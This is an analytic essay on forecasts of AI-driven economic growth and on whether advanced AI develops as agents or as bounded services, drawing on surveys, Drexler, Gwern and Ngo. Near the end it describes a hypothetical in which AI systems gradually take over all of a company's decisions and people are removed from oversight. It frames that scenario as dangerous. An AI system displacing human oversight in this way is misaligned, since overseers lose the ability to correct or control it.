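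Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI specialists, of whom 147 (3%) finished the survey. The team excluded 26 of those for not meeting its criteria. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the pool of well-known economists. The team weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to correct for this. The weighting lowered the growth forecasts somewhat and changed the long-range employment forecasts more.

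### Three scenarios for 2030

Participants estimated which of three scenarios would best describe AI by the end of 2030. The table gives some of the abilities in each.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Shortens years of research to months or days |
| Freelance software work | Half of all one-day jobs | Almost all five-day jobs | Better than every human freelancer |
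| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

AI counts as having an ability only if it can use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into a business could delay its use.

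Economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61%, AI specialists at 62%, the public at 59% and superforecasters at 55%. Every group considered rapid progress the least likely of the three scenarios.

### Forecasts for growth, work and wealth

Economists' median forecast for US growth, taking everything into account, is 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Most of the official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for the earlier period are around 2%, and the two for the later period are 1.3% and 1.6%. Economists therefore expect somewhat faster growth than in the standard projections, but not a sharp change from past growth rates.

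Newer short-term forecasts are similar. In October 2026 the IMF expected US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to Republic World's *IMF Raises Its Forecast for World Growth This Year*. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* gives a range of 1.9% to 2.5% for 2027. Some prominent AI forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher that year.

The economists' median growth forecast for 2025–2029 is 2.0% if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. So even an economist certain of rapid progress would typically expect less than one percentage point of extra growth by 2030. The groups differ more about 2050.

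| Forecast for 2050 (median) | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, taking everything into account | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth after rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour-force participation after rapid progress | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth after rapid progress | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

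Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025, and economists expect it to fall to about 59% by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, largely because the population is ageing. If progress is rapid, they expect it to fall to 55%, and the difference between the two forecasts is equivalent to about 10 million jobs.

These would be large changes, but each has a precedent. Karger and colleagues point out that the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001. Labor force participation was below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. The richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939.

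These forecasts are very uncertain. If AI progresses rapidly, the typical economist's 80% range for economic growth in 2050 runs from 1% to 7%, which includes both stagnation and growth twice as fast as the median forecast.

### Why economists expect modest effects

In their written explanations, economists most often mentioned slow adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Their other forecasts fit this view. Generative AI assisted about 3% of working hours in 2024, and they expect that share to reach only 24% in 2030 even if progress is rapid, and 62% in 2050.

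They also cited an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some thought that very capable AI could reduce output by causing social unrest or by leading many people to stop working. The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all these obstacles.

Economists also expected little from a large public investment in AI. One question described a "Manhattan Project" that would spend 0.4% of US output each year, or about $120 billion, on AI research and infrastructure. Their median estimate was that it would raise growth by 0.2 percentage points in 2030, although a new sales tax to pay for it would offset some of the benefit. They preferred targeted help for workers. While 72% supported retraining, only 14% supported a job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

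### What economists disagree about

Two economists can give different growth forecasts because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about how the same AI would affect growth. To separate these causes, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each economist's answers and combined the curves into one distribution. They then divided its variance, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, into four parts.

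| Source of the variance in growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Disagreement between economists accounts for only about a sixth of the variance in their forecasts for 2030. The rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty, so economists are much less sure of their forecasts than their similar medians suggest. About 98% of the disagreement is over how the economy would respond to a given level of AI. The pattern is the same for labor force participation, wealth, unemployment and household income.

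The scenario probabilities matter so little because economists expect similar growth in each scenario. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to expected growth. By comparison, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts under rapid progress spans 1.6 points, from 2.9% to 4.5%.

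The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios because participants gave ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall forecasts. Economists disagreed widely about how likely slow progress is, with the middle half of their estimates running from 17% to 60%. The calculation therefore miscounts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. But economists' median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so separating the two scenarios would probably reclassify only 1–2% of the total variance.

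Participants may also have imagined different kinds of AI under the same label. Karger and colleagues accept this but doubt that it explains much. In the written answers, most people who departed from the scenarios did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

### Cunningham's contrary reading

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he wrote that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought people differed mainly over how capable AI would become, and much less over how quickly companies would adopt it or how easily it could replace human work.

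Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 published estimates of how much AI could add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, starting with Acemoglu's 0.07. The other two are 18%, from a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30%, from *GATE*, with nothing in between. (Those two figures are total growth rates, so they slightly overstate what AI adds.)

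The gap in the middle supports Cunningham's view. Korinek and Suh assume, as weak-links economists do, that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. They still get 18% growth because their scenario assumes AI can do every task within 20 years. Most of the low estimates consider only the tasks that AI seemed able to affect when the studies were published.

But the list doesn't reliably show how many people hold each view. Several of the low estimates share a method or inputs. The IMF's estimate for Europe uses nearly the same three inputs as Acemoglu's, and the Bank for International Settlements based its assumed productivity gain partly on two earlier estimates in the list. At the high end, *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years.

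Cunningham and Karger's team could both be right, because disagreement about the pace of AI progress matters more to people who think AI has large economic effects. If rapid progress added ten percentage points to growth instead of one, the same disagreement about its probability would contribute about a hundred times as much variance to growth forecasts. That would equal roughly 30% of the current total variance, almost twice what disagreement about economic effects contributes now.

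The survey is good evidence about why economists disagree with one another, though weaker evidence about why they disagree with AI company leaders who expect economic growth above 10%. The AI specialists surveyed expected similar AI progress to the economists but forecast faster growth from it, which supports the view that the disagreement is about AI's economic effects. However, nearly half of these specialists work in policy research, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may have missed the industry's most extreme views.

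People can also accept a scenario without thinking through what it implies. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. When he did ask, he concluded that computers might reach that point and that "things would go bananas" if they did. If an economist in the survey had not yet thought this through, their answers would look like a disagreement about economics.

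### Technologists, economists and their starting beliefs

Incentives to find common ground have not closed the gap between economists and technologists either, according to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). The author, who is sceptical of a sudden break with history, suggests the two sides may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

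People with different starting beliefs can interpret evidence in the same way and still disagree. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 1% chance that growth will exceed 10% a year, and a technologist thinks there is a 30% chance. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if such growth is coming as if it is not. The economist should now put the chance at about 9% and the technologist at about 81%. The gap between them has grown from 29 to 72 percentage points, although neither has made a mistake.

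This explanation fits the economists' frequent appeals to historical growth rates and the lasting disagreement in the 2022 persuasion tournament. It would also help explain why forecasts of AI progress can change while economic forecasts stay the same. LEAP's panellists, surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' participants had, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

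Starting beliefs matter less as evidence accumulates, and economists say they need more. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for urgent work to understand AI's economic effects (Lichtenberg 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*).

### Whether the rapid scenario is extreme enough

No group's median forecast came close to the 30% annual growth that some modellers call explosive. These forecasts count against the explosive-growth models only if the rapid scenario meets the conditions under which those models predict such growth.

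The AI in the scenario is mostly capable enough to cause explosive growth in the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, where growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of tasks. It surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work and shortens years of research to months, so it could do far more than 13% of tasks. But the threshold depends on the work AI actually does, and participants could assume slow adoption. The scenario also doesn't specify how many AI workers the world's chips could run, or require AI to be cheaper than people. Replacing a worker with a machine that costs the same saves no money.

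The forecast dates also weaken the test. The growth forecast for 2030 is an average over 2025–2029, mostly before AI would have reached the abilities described. The forecast for 2050 covers 2045–2049, so a burst of growth confined to the 2030s would not affect it. However, economists probably did not expect such a burst even with rapid progress, since they thought rapid progress would raise the median household's income in 2050 by only about 7%, from $93,000 to $100,000. This evidence is imperfect because they also expected the richest households to gain the most.

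Bottlenecks alone do not explain such modest forecasts. Suppose AI takes over tasks worth 60% of output, the cost of those tasks falls a hundredfold over 20 years, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. By the weak-links calculation, output ends up almost five times as high as it would be without AI, which adds about 8 percentage points to annual growth. If the tasks are worth 80% of output, it ends up about 13 times as high, which adds about 14 points. An economist who accepts the rapid scenario and still expects 3.5% growth must therefore expect slow adoption, costs that stop falling, or serious disruption.

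The survey's method also makes explosive growth harder to detect. Karger and colleagues displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, and they suggest this may have pulled forecasts towards past values. They also capped the combined distributions at 10% growth, so a forecast of 30% looks the same as one of 10%. The cap does not affect the medians, but for AI specialists, at least a tenth of the distribution under rapid progress lies at or above it.

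A more precise test would be to tell economists how much of the economy's work AI does, how many AI workers there are and what they cost, and then ask them to forecast growth in each five-year period. If they still expected 3.5%, they would be rejecting the models' economics. If their forecasts rose steeply, their disagreement with the models would mostly be about adoption and the supply of AI labour.

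## Whether the models and surveys assume agents or services

Many takeoff models count "AI workers", which suggests agents that take jobs the way people do, pursuing a goal over many steps and choosing their own actions. But a large collection of AI services, each performing a bounded task on request, could do the same work. Good and Yudkowsky both pictured a machine that improves itself, so their conclusions might not hold if AI develops as services.

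### Drexler's services model

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made the case for services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that AI could become able to do practically anything without anybody building an agent that can do everything. A service delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources, in a bounded time. In one of his examples, a superhuman translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its task would still begin with one text and end with another.

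In this model, generality comes from the ability to build new services. If a client needs a system that designs aircraft, development services interpret the request, propose a design for the system, train and test it, and upgrade it after use. Developing a service is itself a service, so the collection of services can keep growing until it covers almost every task. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services".

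AI research can speed itself up in the same way. It consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. Drexler reasons that if advances in AI gradually automate all human tasks, they will also automate the remaining human tasks in AI research. Each improvement then speeds up the next without any system rewriting itself. Developers can train, freeze and release a system while a separate process uses the experience of many copies to build its replacement.

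This is compatible with a fast takeoff. Drexler wrote that AI development could reach a pace with "no obvious limits", and that extreme risks could arise sooner than people expected. He disagrees with Good and Yudkowsky mainly about what would improve AI. But his argument assumes that AI will eventually automate every task, and it gives no dates, so it does not answer economists who stress weak links. They mostly question how soon the last tasks will be automated.

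The AI services Drexler described include agents with limited tasks, and he expected people to want AI that plans and acts in the world. But he argued that open-ended, self-modifying agents would offer little that services could not. He also thought competition would push companies and armies to give AI control over fast tactical decisions, but not strategic ones, where speed matters less and people have time to evaluate AI's advice.

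Large language models only partly fit Drexler's 2019 picture of separate specialised systems, because one model can translate, write software and answer medical questions. His newer essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, therefore emphasises roles more than separate systems. It treats intelligence as a resource that developers can copy into thousands of roles. For large projects, Drexler recommends copying the structure of human institutions, with competing models proposing plans, people choosing between them with AI advice, specialised systems carrying out bounded parts, and other systems monitoring the results. His "open agency model" similarly assigns proposals, criticism and implementation to different AI systems.

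The essay also argues that AI can speed up AI development without a breakthrough in "self" improvement. A sympathetic guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, lists this among Drexler's main insights and calls recursive improvement of AI much more inevitable than recursive self-improvement.

### Why competition might favour agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known case that competition favours agents. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's earlier proposal for "tool AI", which would work out the best action and leave people to carry it out, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route.

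Gwern argues on economic grounds that people slow the process down. If human oversight takes half the time of each trading decision, a better algorithm can at most double the speed of trading. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players mainly picked from the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

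He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns more efficiently if it can choose its own data, experiments and thinking time. He adds that an agent should be able to do anything a tool can, since it can always decline to act. This last argument leaves out that the agent may be more expensive to run and harder to check than the tool.

Neither argument applies directly to Drexler's services. One service can call another without waiting for a person, so the economic argument applies only where people remain in the process. The argument about intelligence is partly a disagreement about terms. Gwern counts automated choices about neural network design as agent-like, while Drexler lists automated searches for such designs among the research tasks that AI already helps with.

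Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, objected more directly in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He broadly agreed that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI. But he expected the first strongly superhuman general system to be an agent, mainly because many complex tasks are hard to divide. His example was writing the reply itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

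Ngo accepted that an advanced AI might have separate parts, but he objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each part does. Researchers were already getting better results by training whole systems from input to output than by designing the intermediate steps. He added that if many services needed similar abilities, combining them in one system would probably be more efficient. If they stayed separate, the service that assigned work to all the others would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, which would make it much like the agent Drexler considered unnecessary.

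He also disputed Drexler's view of strategic decisions. He argued that a human chief executive who can no longer improve on AI's advice only adds delay, so competition would push companies to do without one.

As Ngo expected, a single language model can handle many tasks, but companies still give these models bounded assignments, which is what Drexler expected. It remains an open question whether the longest tasks can be divided into such assignments, and takeoff models depend on the answer more than is apparent from their equations.

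### How AI enters the models and the questions

Takeoff models represent AI as copies of a worker, as a share of tasks or as capital that companies buy with their output, and some combine these. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, research labour is just the number of copies multiplied by their speed, so a network of services that did the same amount of work would give the same result. In task-based models, one system might do all the automated tasks or a million systems might do one each.

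The forecasting questions differ more than the models do. Some are about tasks or occupations, some require one system to do everything, and some describe long pieces of independent work.

| Model or question | How AI enters | Could a collection of services qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Ord; Eth and Davidson | Copies of a researcher | Yes, if together they do the whole job |
| Davidson and Houlden | 30 copies per researcher at 30 times human speed | Yes, on the same condition |
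| Cunningham and colleagues | A capability score that raises research effort | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | Replacements for coders, then for researchers | Yes, if they also supply research taste |
| Davidson's 2023 model | Share of cognitive tasks that AI can do | Yes |
| *GATE* | Share of tasks, done by digital workers on chips bought with output | Yes |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Share of tasks in four sectors, with chips bought from output | Yes |
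| Hanson; Aghion and colleagues | Capital that replaces workers | Yes |
| Acemoglu; Korinek and colleagues | Share of tasks and the cost saving on each | Yes |
| Survey question on HLMI | Machines that can do every task | Yes |
| Survey question on FAOL | Machines that can do every occupation | Yes, if they combine into whole jobs |
| LEAP's question on AGI | One system that outperforms professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Only if the panel counts them as one system |
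| Metaculus's questions | One system that passes several tests | Only if they count as one system |
| METR's pilot study | Growth in effective compute, in one version after AI masters month-long projects | Yes, though month-long projects require close coordination |
| Karger and colleagues' scenarios | Lists of abilities, including running laboratories and completing freelance jobs | Yes, if they can work independently for days |

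Korinek and colleagues come closest to measuring autonomy, because they specify how much of its work AI does without a person. The other models mostly leave autonomy implicit in the amount of labour or the share of tasks.

The wording of the forecasting questions could affect their dates. Suppose thousands of separate services together did every task better and more cheaply than people. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have arrived, but LEAP's and Metaculus's questions might still be open because no single system had met their conditions. If a company then sold all the services as a single product with one interface, the panel might decide that AGI had arrived, although the services' abilities had not changed.

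Researchers' forecast dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour may differ partly because some respondents pictured separate tasks and overlooked the work of coordinating them.

### What acceleration requires

AI services that together covered all research tasks could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as well as an agent could. A single agent that could not do some essential task might not meet it. The explosion condition of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise depends on the share of tasks that AI performs and has no term for agency.

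Agents could still matter if they are the only practical way to automate the last tasks. Choosing a research direction, for example, may require remembering years of failed experiments and noticing a connection between them. If Ngo is right that such work is hard to divide among services, people would still have to do it, and it could become the bottleneck.

### When people keep a tenth of the work

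A research project might take 100 days, with each step starting when the previous one ends. If services make 90 days' worth of the work ten times as fast, that part takes 9 days. People do the other 10 days' worth at their usual pace, so the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast overall. The table shows what happens as the services improve.

| Speed-up of the services' 90% | Length of the project | Speed-up of the whole | Share of time on human steps |
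|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 times | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 10.1 days | 9.9 times | 99% |
| Unlimited | 10 days | 10 times | 100% |

An agent that did every step would match the first row if it worked 5.3 times as fast as people, about half the speed of the services. To match the second row, it would have to work 9.2 times as fast as people, while the services work 100 times as fast. As the services got faster, companies would therefore have more reason to accept an agent that was worse at each step but needed no human help, much as Gwern argues.

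The project can also go faster without better services if the existing ones take over more of the human steps. Starting from 19 days, doubling the services' speed cuts the total to 14.5 days, and so does giving them half of the human steps at the original tenfold speed-up.

These limits apply to how quickly one project finishes. While services work on it, the researchers can start another. Each project needs 10 days of their time instead of 100, so the same staff could complete up to ten times as many independent projects, each taking 19 days. If each project needs the results of the one before, they can't overlap, and progress is only 5.3 times as fast.

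Drexler expected human roles to shift from technical work towards describing tasks and evaluating results. He thought basic research could run with relatively little human guidance, because its results need not affect the world directly, while products would need much more guidance. If a person only approves the overall plan, human steps might take 1% of the original time instead of 10%, and the maximum speedup would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. Frequent approval of small steps would keep the maximum low.

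The form of AI can therefore change the initial speed-up, on which Davidson and Houlden's results depend heavily. Their simulations assume that AI does all the research, and about 42% of the runs start with software improving more than ten times as fast as before. Those starting speeds would be impossible if a tenth of each project still depended on people and the projects had to be done one after another.

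Dividing the work between services or agents also creates extra work. If explanations and checks at each handover add a total of 5 days to the 19-day project, the speed-up falls from 5.3 to 4.2. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding agents and computing power brings more loss and repetition, and predicts that AI progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. In Jones's equation, such waste lowers λ, the gain from adding parallel researchers. If β is 0.5, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 would reduce r from 1.2 to 0.8, which is below the threshold for acceleration when labour is the only input.

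It is unclear whether this problem would be worse for agents or for services. Services may lose important context when they pass work along, as in Ngo's essay example, while a thousand copies of the same agent may all try the same idea. Drexler would have some systems criticise the others, which could catch mistakes but would also use computing power.

### How often research agents need help

OpenAI's targets for automating research give some evidence on the human steps that remain. The company aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it said it had reached this goal by its own measures (Fortune, 2026). Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that can set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

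The intern works on an assignment over many steps, as an agent does, but people choose the assignment, as they would for a service.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company uses such systems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed research infrastructure and monitored experiments, and high-level planning was a small part of their work. People therefore still did most of the planning, much as Drexler predicted in 2019, though this could be a temporary stage before agents learn to plan.

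An agent can need help with half of all tasks without leaving half of the work to people. Suppose an agent completes a six-hour task in 36 minutes. If it also has to wait five minutes for a researcher to answer a question, the task still gets done about 8.8 times as fast as before. If it waits an hour, the speed-up falls to 3.75. OpenAI's figure counts interventions but doesn't measure how long they take, so it cannot replace the 10% in the example.

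It does suggest that longer projects would rarely finish without human help. If exactly half of such tasks needed help, independently, only about 3% of projects of five such tasks would finish without it. The true figure could be higher if the difficult tasks cluster in a few projects, or with the newest models, since a six-month average includes weaker ones.

The selection of tasks makes the figure harder to interpret. Researchers probably choose tasks they expect agents to manage, and the figure covers only successes, so it leaves out tasks that agents failed even with help. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's charts of success also exclude uncertain outcomes, and that how long agents run does not show how much useful research they produce.

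OpenAI's staff ran a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026. eWeek reports that the increase was correlated with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but that computing power had also grown substantially. The number of experiments therefore does not show how much the agents sped up research.

OpenAI's plan for a more independent automated researcher weakens Drexler's claim that there is little incentive to build such agents. A leading company evidently sees value in removing human steps from research, as Gwern and Ngo would expect. The plan does not refute Drexler, because he was writing about open-ended agents that modify themselves, and an automated researcher could consist of many bounded parts.

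### Adoption and control of the gains

Agents and services could also spread through the economy at different speeds. A company can buy one service at a time, test it separately and connect it to its existing software, but somebody then has to redesign the work around it. An agent that did a whole job would require less of this redesign, but the company would have to trust it with more decisions and accept responsibility for its mistakes.

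Drexler expects AI to get around many of these obstacles. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* suggests that organisations will split jobs into parts that suit AI, replace whole processes instead of adjusting each part, and bypass institutions that cannot change. If so, services might spread quickly without imitating human jobs. The essay is a way to think about possibilities rather than a forecast, so it does not settle the disagreement with economists who expect adoption to take decades.

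Who gains depends partly on which steps people still do. In the example, human work rises from 10% to 53% of the project's time. Workers who can do those steps might become more valuable, because a delay in their work delays the rest of the project. If an agent then takes over those steps, more of the gain is likely to go to the owners of AI models and chips.

Services also make it easier for many companies to compete, since each can specialise in one task. This is closer to Hanson's economy of shared improvements than to Yudkowsky's single project that outgrows the world. But one company could own a full set of research services and keep the improvements to itself, and several rivals could sell similar agents. Who owns the leading models, data and chips probably matters more than whether the AI consists of agents or services.

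Services could also merge into something like an agent. Ngo imagined a company gradually removing people until its AI systems made and carried out all its decisions, perhaps with the goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.
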